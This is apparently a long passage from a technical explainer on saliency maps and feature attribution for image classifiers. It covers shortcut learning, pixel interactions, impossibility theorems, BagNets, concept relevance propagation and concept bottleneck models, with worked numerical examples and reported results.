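Sometimes a viewer doesn't need to know what the network found at a bright spot, because nothing there should affect the answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that seemed to recognise horses well. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language.) The heatmap for one horse photograph was brightest in the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such a tag.

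Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the program's answer, and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The program was an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors (statistical summaries of an image), rather than a neural network. A neural network tested on the same collection highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected its answer.

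*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that heatmaps also showed that boats were recognised by the water and trains by the rails. In extreme cases, such as the tag, a single heatmap can expose the problem.

Neural networks can learn similar shortcuts. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that a version of VGG16 uses watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found in 2021 that a network had learned to use a hospital's tag in the top right corner of a medical image. *Saliency Maps* explains that the tag was related to the diagnosis because the hospitals had different proportions of patients with the disease.

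A heatmap is enough in such cases if it is faithful, the evidence is clearly separate from the object, and any use of that evidence would be wrong. The program would be rejected whether it responded to the tag's letters or just to the tag's contrast.

Repairing a network may require more detail than a heatmap gives. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that answered "wolf" if a photograph had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. A heatmap that highlights the snow is enough to show that the classifier ignores the animal. It doesn't show whether the classifier would also label a husky on pale sand a wolf, which someone choosing new training photographs would need to know.

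Heatmaps are much better at exposing a flawed network than at confirming that a network is sound. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes using heatmaps in medical imaging to check whether a tool focuses on the relevant parts of an image. This check can reveal that a network relies on a hospital's tag in the image. But heat over a diseased lung doesn't show whether the network is responding to the disease or to a tube that doctors inserted to treat it.

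A dark area is ambiguous too, since it can mean that the network found nothing there or that evidence for and against the class cancelled out. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play a pinball video game, and its heatmaps showed almost nothing on the flippers. Watching the games resolved the ambiguity, because the network scored by nudging the table and didn't use the flippers at all.

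People can also miss a shortcut when a heatmap shows its location. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added at the borders to make each photograph square. In aeroplane photographs, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only when a program grouped the heatmaps of many photographs by similarity. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

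## What is lost when each pixel gets its own score

Showing all 512 channels separately would still leave out how parts of the image jointly affect the network. A network can respond to a relation between two parts, such as whether a pair of eyes match, but a saliency map only has a score for each eye, not for the match. Researchers call the effect of several pixels together an interaction when it differs from the sum of their separate effects.

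Zhou and Kainz (2018) argued in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* that gradient maps can't measure a pixel's relevance accurately because they ignore interactions. The same objection applies to most other saliency maps.

### Two functions with the same map

Take an image of two pixels, with −1 for black, 0 for mid-grey and 1 for white, and two very simple models:

f = x₁x₂

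g = (x₁ + x₂)/2

The first model checks whether the pixels match, and the second measures their average brightness. When both pixels are white, both models output 1. With mid-grey as the baseline, the standard methods give these scores to the two pixels:

| Method | Product f | Average g |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
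| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

After the software scales each map to its own maximum, all eight maps are identical. But the models behave very differently on other images:

| Image | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Both white | 1 | 1 |
| One white, one black | −1 | 0 |
| Both black | 1 | −1 |

Scaling isn't the only cause. The model x₁ + x₂ − 1 has the same output and gradient as f when both pixels are white, but it outputs −3 when both are black.

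A different baseline can separate f from g, but not helpfully. With a black baseline, each pixel gets a score of 1 for g. But f outputs 1 at both ends of the path, so by completeness its integrated gradients scores add up to 0. Each pixel gets 0, and the map is blank even though f's output depends entirely on the two pixels.

A map has too few scores to describe every relation among an image's regions. If each of two regions can be visible or hidden, the network has four possible outputs. Subtracting the output for the fully hidden image from each of the others gives three differences, but the map has only two scores. With 49 regions, there are about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ differences and 49 scores.

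### Finding the pixels in a relation

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduced the benchmark that Katakam later used for the tests on small images. Its images contain shapes made of four squares, as in Tetris, against a noisy background. In the hardest of its four tasks, called XOR, every image contains a T and an L. In one class, both shapes are lighter than the background or both are darker, while in the other class one is lighter and one is darker.

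This is the product example with shapes instead of pixels. A light T is equally common in both classes, so the T alone gives no information about the class, and neither does the L.

Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with random maps and edge detectors. They measured how much of each map's total score fell on the shapes in the images, how many of its highest-scoring pixels did, and how far the scores would have to move to match the shapes. Many methods often did no better than the random maps and edge detectors.

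Katakam reported in 2026 that every method failed on XOR. The table shows how much the maps overlapped the shapes for three of the tasks. For XOR, it also shows how often the highest-scoring pixel fell on a shape. The last row is for one of Katakam's own methods, which squares each pixel's gradient and averages the squares over the training images to produce one map for the whole collection.

| Method | Moved and rotated shapes | Multiplicative signal | XOR | XOR: peak on a shape |
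|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.061 | 0.060 | −0.008 | 4.8% |
| Plain gradient | 0.225 | 0.090 | −0.038 | 20.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.165 | −0.025 | 32.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.540 | 0.048 | −0.142 | 20.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.098 | 0.014 | −0.017 | 0% |
| Average squared gradient | 0.080 | 0.337 | −0.062 | 49.7% |

Integrated gradients again did best on moved and rotated shapes and no better than random on the multiplicative task. The average squared gradient did the opposite, because averaging over many images removes noise when the shape stays in one place but blurs the map when the shape moves.

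Some overlap scores for XOR are negative, which makes them hard to interpret, because Katakam defines overlap as the intersection over union of the thresholded map and the correct pixels, and this can't be negative. The paper attributes the negative values to maps that give more credit to the background than to the shapes, but that would only bring an ordinary overlap score close to zero. Random maps score about 0.06 on the other tasks and −0.008 on XOR, so the XOR scores seem to be on a different scale.

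One possible cause is that the list of correct pixels counted dark shapes as −1. This would also explain why the peak of a random map fell on a shape only 4.8% of the time. Two four-pixel shapes cover 12.5% of an 8 × 8 image, but the observed rate is closer to the 6.25% expected if only light shapes counted.

The other XOR results suggest that several methods did find the shapes. The peaks of the plain gradient and integrated gradients fell on a shape about four times as often as random peaks. Integrated gradients also beat random maps on deletion (0.459 against 0.550, lower is better) and insertion (0.638 against 0.569, higher is better).

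Katakam argues that gradient methods fail on XOR because the gradients cancel out on average, but this doesn't explain why a map of one image would fail. In the product example, the gradient for the first pixel is x₂, which is 1 in some images and −1 in others. These values average to zero over many images, but in any single image the gradient has magnitude 1.

Gradient maps of a relation can still highlight the wrong pixels. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example in which the class is the sign of s₁s₂, but the model sees only

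x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

where d is noise unrelated to the class. The best model uses x₃ to remove the noise:

F = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

If s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the gradient is (1, 3, 2). The third input contains only noise, yet it gets a higher score than the first.

The PatternLocal method extends Haufe's distinction between filters and patterns to models of this kind. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one image, such as LIME's. It then measures how each input varies with the approximation's output across real training images similar to that image. In the example, this changes the scores from (1, 3, 2) to (1, 3, 0), which correctly removes the noise.

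On 64 × 64 versions of the benchmark's images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on XOR. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings on images where they knew the correct pixels, which users of real photographs can't do. PatternLocal needs images in which a given position shows roughly the same thing each time, as in brain scans. The researchers warn that it may not work on ordinary photographs.

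Even the corrected scores don't show how the signals combine. A model that computes s₁ + 3s₂ would have the same scores of 1 and 3 for the first two inputs. In the XOR task, a perfect map highlights the T and the L in every image of both classes, so a method can score perfectly without showing the rule that separates them.

### The impossibility theorem

A separate score may not even show how the output responds to one pixel. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

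- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near an image, such as whether its output rises or falls as a pixel gets brighter. The user sees only the scores. Let p₁ be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer when the model has the first behaviour, and p₂ the same for the second. According to the theorem,

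p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1

A coin toss (½ + ½) and always giving the first answer (1 + 0) both total 1 without using the scores, so the scores can't guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the image but receive the same score. The following functions illustrate this for a single pixel with value 1 and baseline 0. By completeness, the pixel's score is the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

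| Function | Score | Effect of raising the pixel slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Output rises |
| 3x up to x = ½, then 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |
| 2x up to x = ½, then 2 − 2x | 0 | Output falls |
| Always 0 | 0 | None |

The first two functions have the same score but respond in opposite directions. The last two both score 0, although the output of one is changing steeply. So a positive score doesn't mean raising the pixel raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean the pixel has no effect on the output.

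In general, the proof keeps the model's behaviour near the image fixed and changes the function farther away to give the score any chosen value. Linearity extends this to images with many pixels, because pixels that don't affect the output get a score of zero, so the one that does gets the whole difference in output. The proof doesn't require any interaction between pixels.

The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, which a black image usually does. The set of possible models must be rich enough to include the bent functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores are reliable.

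The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to a pixel, provided the changes are small enough. Occlusion isn't complete either, because in the product example its scores add up to 2 although the output changes by only 1. But a method can be unreliable even when the theorem doesn't apply to it, and occlusion still gave f and g the same map.

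The theorem about guarantees covers worst-case functions, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of the score did not match the direction of the slope for between a quarter and half of the curves.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including three collections of small images. They used each method to predict whether raising one input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images they were also close to guessing.

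The image results are less worrying than they look because the experiments tested single pixels, while people usually read a heatmap by its larger regions. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't show how often maps of regions mislead people.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define exactly what they want to know and then run the model on images chosen to answer it. For example, suppose a user wants to detect whether changing some pixels by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%, and the output never changes faster than the pixels do. For one pixel, the chance of detecting such an effect with n random tests is at least

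1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

Five tests give a 92% chance. But for ten pixels, such as those of a small watermark, the effect may appear only for particular combinations of values, so Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% would require about 20,000 tests. If the number keeps growing at this rate, 20 pixels would require about 200 million tests.

More specific questions take much less computation. Checking whether the network's answer changes when a watermark disappears takes two runs, one with the watermark and one without. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the horse classifier's shortcut this way. One run on two black pixels also distinguishes f from g.

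### Networks whose evidence simply adds up

Scoring each pixel separately loses no information about interactions between regions if the network doesn't use any. Brendel and Bethge (2019) designed such networks, called BagNets, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which cover only one position. This limited the receptive fields in the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side.

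A BagNet computes a logit for each class from each patch and averages the logits over all patches:

S_c = (1/N) Σₚ s_c(patch p)

The heatmap for class c is the set of values s_c, computed with the same arithmetic as in CAM. A value in an ordinary CAM can depend on most of the photograph, but in a BagNet each value depends only on its own small patch, so the map shows exactly how much that patch contributed to the logit.

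A BagNet using 33-pixel patches ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.1% for VGG16. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. BagNets are slower than ResNet-50 (155 images per second versus 570) because they shrink the activation grid less.

In the maps, fingers against a greenish background counted as evidence for "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, and text on T-shirts and websites counted as evidence for "book jacket". Since the patches don't interact, an image of five loose wheels would have more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

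A BagNet heatmap shows exactly how much each patch contributes to a class score, but it doesn't show how the network combines pixels within a 33×33-pixel patch, which it can do in complicated ways. Each patch's score for a class also combines 2,048 features into one number, so information is still lost by adding channels together.

Brendel and Bethge also measured how close ordinary networks come to adding up the effects of separate patches. They replaced a quarter of each image's patches with the patches' average colours, first one at a time and then all together. If the patches don't interact, the separate drops in the logit add up to the joint drop. For VGG16, the sum of the separate drops was closely correlated with the joint drop when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The correlation was weaker in deeper, more accurate networks.

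This correlation can miss an interaction completely. For the product f = x₁x₂, hiding either pixel alone lowers the output by x₁x₂, so the two separate drops add up to 2x₁x₂. Hiding both pixels together lowers it by only x₁x₂. The sum of the separate drops is always twice the joint drop, so the correlation is 1, even though f consists entirely of an interaction between the two pixels.

Other evidence suggested that VGG16 depends little on how the parts of an image fit together. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that kept the small details but destroyed the overall arrangement, VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. BagNet heatmaps also predicted which patches influenced VGG16, ResNet and DenseNet better than several attribution methods applied directly to those networks. A map of separate scores may therefore be a fair summary for VGG16, but less so for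 the deeper networks, where distant parts interact more.

### Scoring pairs

The most direct way to measure an interaction is to hide two regions separately and together:

I(i, j) = s(x) − s(i hidden) − s(j hidden) + s(both hidden)

This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product f and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for the average g, so the pair score distinguishes the two models that had identical maps.

A negative pair score means that the two regions partly replace each other, while a positive score means that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example of a car with two wheels, the probability is 0.9 with both wheels visible, still 0.9 with either one hidden, and 0.2 with both hidden. The wheels' pair score is therefore 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7.

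The number of scores grows quickly with the number of regions:

| Division of a 224 × 224 image | Regions | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid | 49 | 1,176 | 18,424 |
| 14 × 14 grid | 196 | 19,110 | 1.2 million |
| Single pixels | 50,176 | 1.3 billion | 21 trillion |

Each pair of regions needs its own run of the network, in addition to one run for each region and one for the full image. A 7 × 7 grid therefore takes 1,226 runs, which is fewer than RISE uses, but a 14 × 14 grid takes 19,307. The results also don't fit on a single heatmap, so a viewer would have to look at a separate map of partners for each region. Hiding regions also brings back the problem of what to replace them with, and here two regions must be replaced at once.

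A pair score can also miss a relation because other regions are visible. If the car had three visible wheels and any one were enough, hiding two would change nothing, and every pair of wheels would score 0. The Shapley interaction index solves this by averaging the pair score over all the ways of hiding the other regions. With 49 regions, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ ways for each pair, so in practice a program has to sample them.

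Second derivatives measure interactions between pixels without hiding any of them. ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is the rate at which the gradient for one pixel changes as another pixel changes. It is 1 for the product of two pixel values and 0 for their average. One more backward pass gives one pixel's second derivatives with all the others, so a complete table for a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels would take 50,176 passes.

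These second derivatives don't work directly on ReLU networks, which consist of linear pieces with no curvature. For example, a ReLU network can compute the smaller of two inputs exactly, but the second derivative of that function is 0 everywhere except where the inputs are equal. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the pair score from hiding is 1, but the second derivative is 0.

Integrated Hessians replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve, so it explains a slightly different network. It applies integrated gradients twice, first to the output and then to each pixel's score. In the product example, this splits the first pixel's score, x₁x₂/2, into ¼ for the pixel itself and ¼ for its interaction with the second pixel. In the average, the pixel keeps its whole score of ½ and the interaction gets 0. The method therefore distinguishes the two models, but it assigns each pixel in the product an effect of its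 own, even though neither pixel has any effect when the other is mid-grey.

Katakam suggests another possible source of information about interactions: the average product of two pixels' gradients. The table that supplies the average squared gradients also contains this value for each pair of pixels, but the method discards it. The value doesn't measure interaction directly, though. If both pixels are white or black at random, it is 0 for the model that multiplies the pixels and ¼ for the model that averages them, so it is larger for the model without an interaction.

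Pair scores also miss relations among three or more regions. Compare two models of three pixels:

u = x₁x₂x₃

v = (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/3

When all three pixels are white, both models output 1. Every pair has a score of 1 in u and ⅓ in v, so the scaled pair scores are identical, just as the scaled pixel scores were for f and g. When all three pixels are black, u outputs −1 and v outputs 1.

Even with only two pixels, a pair score measures how strongly the pixels interact but doesn't identify the rule that combines them. For example, a rule that multiplies the two inputs and a rule that takes the smaller one have the same output, occlusion scores and pair score when both pixels are white, but when both are black, the product is 1 and the smaller input is −1.

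## Finding groups of neurons within one image

An explanation of one photograph can keep a layer's channels separate instead of adding them at each position. But a layer such as conv5_3 has far too many numbers to show a viewer, so every method needs a rule for which ones to combine.

### Crediting channels

Channel attribution starts from the same products as HiResCAM, each neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the logit. It then adds them over positions instead of channels:

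C_k = Σₚ Aₖ(p) × ∂S_c/∂Aₖ(p)

In a hypothetical example, a photograph of a dog on a lawn has four positions and three channels. The gradient for "dog" is 2 throughout the floppy ear channel, 1 throughout the fur channel and 0 throughout the grass channel.

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Grass | Heat for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, head | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2, neck | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3, lawn | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
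| 4, head and lawn | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Channel's contribution | 16 | 7 | 0 | 23 |

The last column is the HiResCAM map and the bottom row is the channel attribution. The row shows that ears contributed more than twice as much as fur, but not that some of the fur channel's contribution came from the lawn, whose texture weakly activates that channel. Contributions can also cancel within a total, so a channel that contributes 5 at one position and −5 at another gets 0.

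*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows each channel in GoogLeNet as a synthesised picture of what activates it. The viewer can also open the channel's activation map, which shows how the channel responds across the image but not how those responses affect the network's answer.

The same calculation works between layers if the response of a later channel replaces the logit. It can show which earlier detectors contributed to a floppy ear detector. Hesse and colleagues used this estimate to separate one channel's responses to clocks from its responses to cauliflower.

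The article describes attribution as most trustworthy between adjacent layers, because the step between them is nearly linear. Across more layers, interactions make it less certain how to divide the credit. The article also reports, from experience rather than measurement, that attribution from high-level features is more consistent than attribution from pixels.

### Factoring the activation tensor

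Channels that respond together can be treated as one unit. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, found such units with non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes a table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns:

1. Flatten the activation tensor into a table A, with one row for each position and one column for each channel.
2. Choose the number of groups, k.
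3. Find two smaller tables, H and W, with no negative numbers, that make the squared difference between A and HW as small as possible.
4. Reshape each column of H into a grid and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.

Each group then has a place map, from H, and a channel recipe, from W. The map shows where the group is active, and the recipe gives the proportions in which its channels respond. With two groups, the dog photograph factors exactly:

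| Channel recipe (W) | Floppy ear | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog group | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn group | 0 | 1 | 3 |

| Place map (H) | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog group | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lawn group | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At position 4, adding the two groups, each with a weight of 1, gives (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3), which matches the activations. The fur channel belongs to both groups, so the factorisation separates fur on the dog from the false response on the lawn.

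Non-negative matrix factorization suits activations after ReLU because they are never negative. Principal component analysis also factors a table, but it allows negative numbers, so its patterns can cancel each other out. This makes a single pattern hard to interpret.

Each group's contribution to the output can also be calculated. One unit of the dog recipe contributes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 to the logit, and the dog map adds up to 4, so the dog group contributes 20. The lawn group contributes the other 3. With a contribution for each of the two maps, a viewer can see that the lawn slightly raised the score for "dog".

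The saving is much larger in a real layer. Six groups in conv5_3 need 196 × 6 numbers for the maps and 6 × 512 for the recipes, or 4,248 in total, about 4% of the original 100,352. With only six groups, the factorisation is approximate. Every position in a group must follow the same recipe, so if one part of the dog has unusually strong fur responses, the excess may go into the remainder, which the maps don't show.

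The result also depends on the number of groups, k. Collins and colleagues factored photographs of a gymnast using VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16. With k = 1, the group covered most of the body. Setting k = 2 separated the midsection from the limbs, k = 3 separated the arms from the legs, and k = 4 added a group for the beam. This suggests a sensible hierarchy, but no single k is correct, and with k = 1 the group may cover the background instead of the object.

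The maps are also coarse. With one group of neurons, their overlap with the whole object ranged from 41% for the Taj Mahal to 65% for elephants. Fitting the maps to the photograph raised these figures to 51% and 76%, but the added detail came from the photograph, not the layer.

The factorisation also does not use the arrangement of the positions. Shuffling the rows of A shuffles the place maps in the same way and leaves the recipes unchanged. A group can therefore combine ears with fur, but whether the ears are above the eyes does not affect the grouping.

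### Why the groups belong to one photograph

The recipes fit the combinations in one photograph, and another photograph may contain different ones. Suppose the next dog has pointed ears and one position has activations of (0, 4, 0), which is fur alone. The closest match from the two old recipes is about (1.5, 1.1, 1.0). This match includes a floppy ear and some grass that the network didn't detect, and leaves out most of the fur.

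*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computes new groups for each image. This makes images hard to compare, since "group 2" in one photograph has no connection with "group 2" in the next. Collins and colleagues factor the activations from several photographs together, so the images share the same groups. *CRAFT* (2022) learns groups from many image crops, then keeps them fixed and computes only how strongly each one is present in a new image. Shared groups may fit any single image less closely because they have to suit many.

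The groups also depend on whether the method factors activations or attributions. Factoring activations favours whatever the network detected most strongly, even something that hardly affects the answer, such as a lawn. Factoring attributions instead favours what affected the answer, but the method then needs some adjustment because attributions can be negative.

The groups of neurons also have no names. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) replaces them with directions tied to phrases such as "pointy ears", and describes its maps as finer than those from matrix factorisation.

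### Passing relevance through one channel

Achtibat and colleagues separated the eye features in the age example with concept relevance propagation (CRP), which adds one term to the rule of layer-wise relevance propagation:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × δⱼ × Rⱼ

The new term, δⱼ, is 1 for neurons in the chosen channel and 0 for all others in that layer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a class and pass its relevance down to the layer of interest.
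2. Add up the relevance in each channel, and pick the channels with the highest totals.
3. Keep the relevance in one of these channels and set the rest to zero.
4. Continue down to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for that channel.
5. Repeat for the other channels, and find example images that show what each one detects.

Suppose an ear channel has a relevance of 6 and a fur channel has 4. If a patch supplied half of the ear channel's input and a quarter of the fur channel's, the patch gets 3 on the ear map and 1 on the fur map. Ordinary relevance propagation would show only the total, 4. The maps for all of a layer's channels add up to the ordinary heatmap, so CRP divides that heatmap without changing it. Any fault in the underlying rule, such as ignoring the class, also affects the channel maps.

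The example images in step 5 are those in which the channel was most relevant, which aren't always those in which it was most active. For one photograph of a safe, the ordinary heatmap highlighted a watermark across the middle. The images in which the channels involved were most active suggested that they detected white strokes, but the images in which they were most relevant showed that the network used them mainly for written characters.

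Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 most relevant filters for the watermark, one after another. The network's confidence changed, but it could still recognise the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive. One of the filters also helped recognise whistles, mops and can openers in photographs with similar watermarks. It also had legitimate uses, including detecting a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could have caused errors on images the network had classified correctly.

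CRP can also separate channels whose activation maps look alike. Four filters in another VGG16 all responded to buttons, in partly overlapping places. For "remote control", two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth filter had little or no relevance for either class but mattered for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four filters because they respond together would lose a distinction that the network uses.

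Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study to test whether these explanations help people. They trained two networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Each method had its own group of 25 people. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

| Explanation | Correct when the network used the border | Correct when it did not |
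|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP clearly did best, but participants still said the border mattered in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect. They also rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. The integrated gradients group was the most confident, at about 77%, despite performing no better than chance. Participants knew in advance to look for the border, so the study doesn't show that CRP would reveal a shortcut nobody suspected.

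CRP's simplest form assumes that each channel represents one concept. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may be spread over several channels, and that a channel may have several meanings. Choosing example images by their relevance to one class can leave out a channel's meanings that don't matter for that class. But when a concept is spread over several channels, the heatmap for one channel still shows only part of the concept.

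### Ranking the filters behind an error

When a network makes a mistake, *Where do Models go Wrong?* ranks its filters by how strongly their weights affect the error. The score of filter k is

sₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ |∂L/∂θᵢ|

where the sum runs over the filter's nₖ weights θᵢ. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the method needs the correct label. Filters in early layers tend to have high scores for every image. The method corrects for this by subtracting the filter's average score over a collection of images and dividing by its standard deviation.

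For example, an early filter might score 0.30 on an image, with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A later filter might score 0.03, with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005. After the correction, they score 1 and 4, so the later filter stands out even though its original score was a tenth as large.

The researchers tested the ranking by switching off filters in ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs that it had misclassified. Switching off the 100 highest-ranked filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most mistakes, 12%. Switching off more filters corrected fewer mistakes, probably because the network also needs some of them to recognise the right class. The highest-ranked filters therefore affect the error, but switching them off seldom corrects it.

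They also adjusted filters instead of removing them. For each misclassified photograph, they took one training step that changed only its 150 highest-ranked filters. This corrected as many photographs as updating the whole network. The result is partly expected, because the method selects filters whose weights strongly affect that photograph's loss. A better test used other misclassified photographs that had similar filter scores but were not used in the adjustment. Adjusting the highest-ranked filters corrected more of these than adjusting random ones.

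Photographs with similar scores were often misclassified for the same reason. Many of the pictures in which the network confused beagles and basset hounds hid the dogs' legs or showed the dogs from above. Leg length is a main difference between the breeds.

The filter scores contain no positions, so a second calculation finds the pixels that most affect the scores of the chosen filters. In one case, ResNet-50 labelled a great white shark "killer whale". The pixel map highlighted a seal and a boat, and the researchers hid parts of the photograph to test it:

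| Hidden area | "Killer whale" | "Great white shark" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 4.1% |
| Seal | 53.5% | 11.8% |
| Seal and boat | 24.2% | 43.9% |
| Seal, boat and less bright areas of the map | 12.9% | 58.7% |

Hiding the areas that the map left dark made the mistake worse, so the improvement wasn't simply due to covering part of the image. The researchers suggest that the network associates sea animals near man-made structures with killer whales. When they pasted the highlighted region into 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39, but by only 3.75% on average, much less than the region's effect in the original photograph.

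We can't tell which of a filter's weights are at fault once their gradients are averaged, or which way the weights should change once the signs are removed. The ranking also doesn't show what a filter detects.

### Giving the maps names

Several recent methods produce a separate heatmap for each named concept. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, do this for a network that is already trained. A language model suggests visual features for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program finds them in photographs. ConEx then averages the network's activations for segments with the feature and subtracts the average for segments without it. The resulting channel weights produce a map of where the concept appears:

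M(p) = ReLU(Σₖ vₖ Aₖ(p))

Here vₖ is the concept's weight for channel k. ConEx multiplies this map by a map of relevance to the class, so a beak the network detected but didn't use stays dark. It combines the concepts into one heatmap, weighting each by how much the class probability falls when that concept's region is blacked out.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the combined heatmap scored 59.1% for insertion and 8.5% for deletion, against 54.8% and 12.7% for Grad-CAM. These scores evaluate the combined heatmap, not the names. In a study, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five sets of example images. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, against 58.5% and 34.3% for two earlier concept methods, ACE and MCD. Participants could select up to three answers, so chance was higher than one in five.

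ConEx can show only concepts that are on its list and that the segmentation program can find. On ImageNet, the concepts it kept covered 37% of the object on average, which means much of what the network used may have no name. ConEx is also slower than Grad-CAM. For vision transformers, it can rank concepts across a collection of images but can't map them in a single image.

Concept bottleneck models are networks that first compute a score for each named concept and then use only those scores to choose a class. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) extended this design with SALF-CBM, which also maps where each concept appears in the image. For each training image, they drew a red circle at each of 49 positions in turn and used CLIP to measure how well each concept matched the circled area. They then trained one layer to reproduce these scores from an existing network's activations.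 The model pools each 7 × 7 concept map into a single number and classifies the image with a weighted sum of these numbers, much as CAM does with channels.

This design had little effect on accuracy. With few concepts per class, SALF-CBM classified 75.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 74.4% for the original ResNet-50 with a similarly restricted last layer. It was slightly less accurate on bird species, at 74.4% against 76.0%. Its heatmaps outlined objects better than Grad-CAM's, with an overlap of 58.3% against 53.3%. But that test used the names of whole classes as concepts, so it doesn't show how well the model locates parts or properties.

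A user can also test a correction with the maps. SALF-CBM labelled a traffic light "parking meter", and its maps showed that it had detected signs where the lights were. Increasing the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that area changed the answer to "traffic light". The classifier receives only the pooled values, so if the pooling is an average, the same increase over an equally large patch of sky would have had the same effect. A concept's name can also describe something that no still photograph shows, as "the ability to change color" does.

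*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar model with losses that encourage accurate concepts and compact maps. On a collection of images with outlined parts and properties, the model identified 90.2% of the concepts and 99.1% of the classes correctly. Its concept maps overlapped the right areas by only 16.2%, slightly less than the 17.1% for Grad-CAM maps of CSS, an earlier bottleneck model. However, more of the area its maps highlighted was inside the outlines, 44.6% compared with 39.3% for CSS. So a model can name a concept correctly while its map mostly highlights something else.

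Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) address this mismatch in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*. In one of their examples, an earlier model correctly detected a lamp's shade, but its heatmap peaked on the stem. They trained their model, EA-CBM, on images with outlined parts and rewarded it when the evidence for each concept fell inside the outline.

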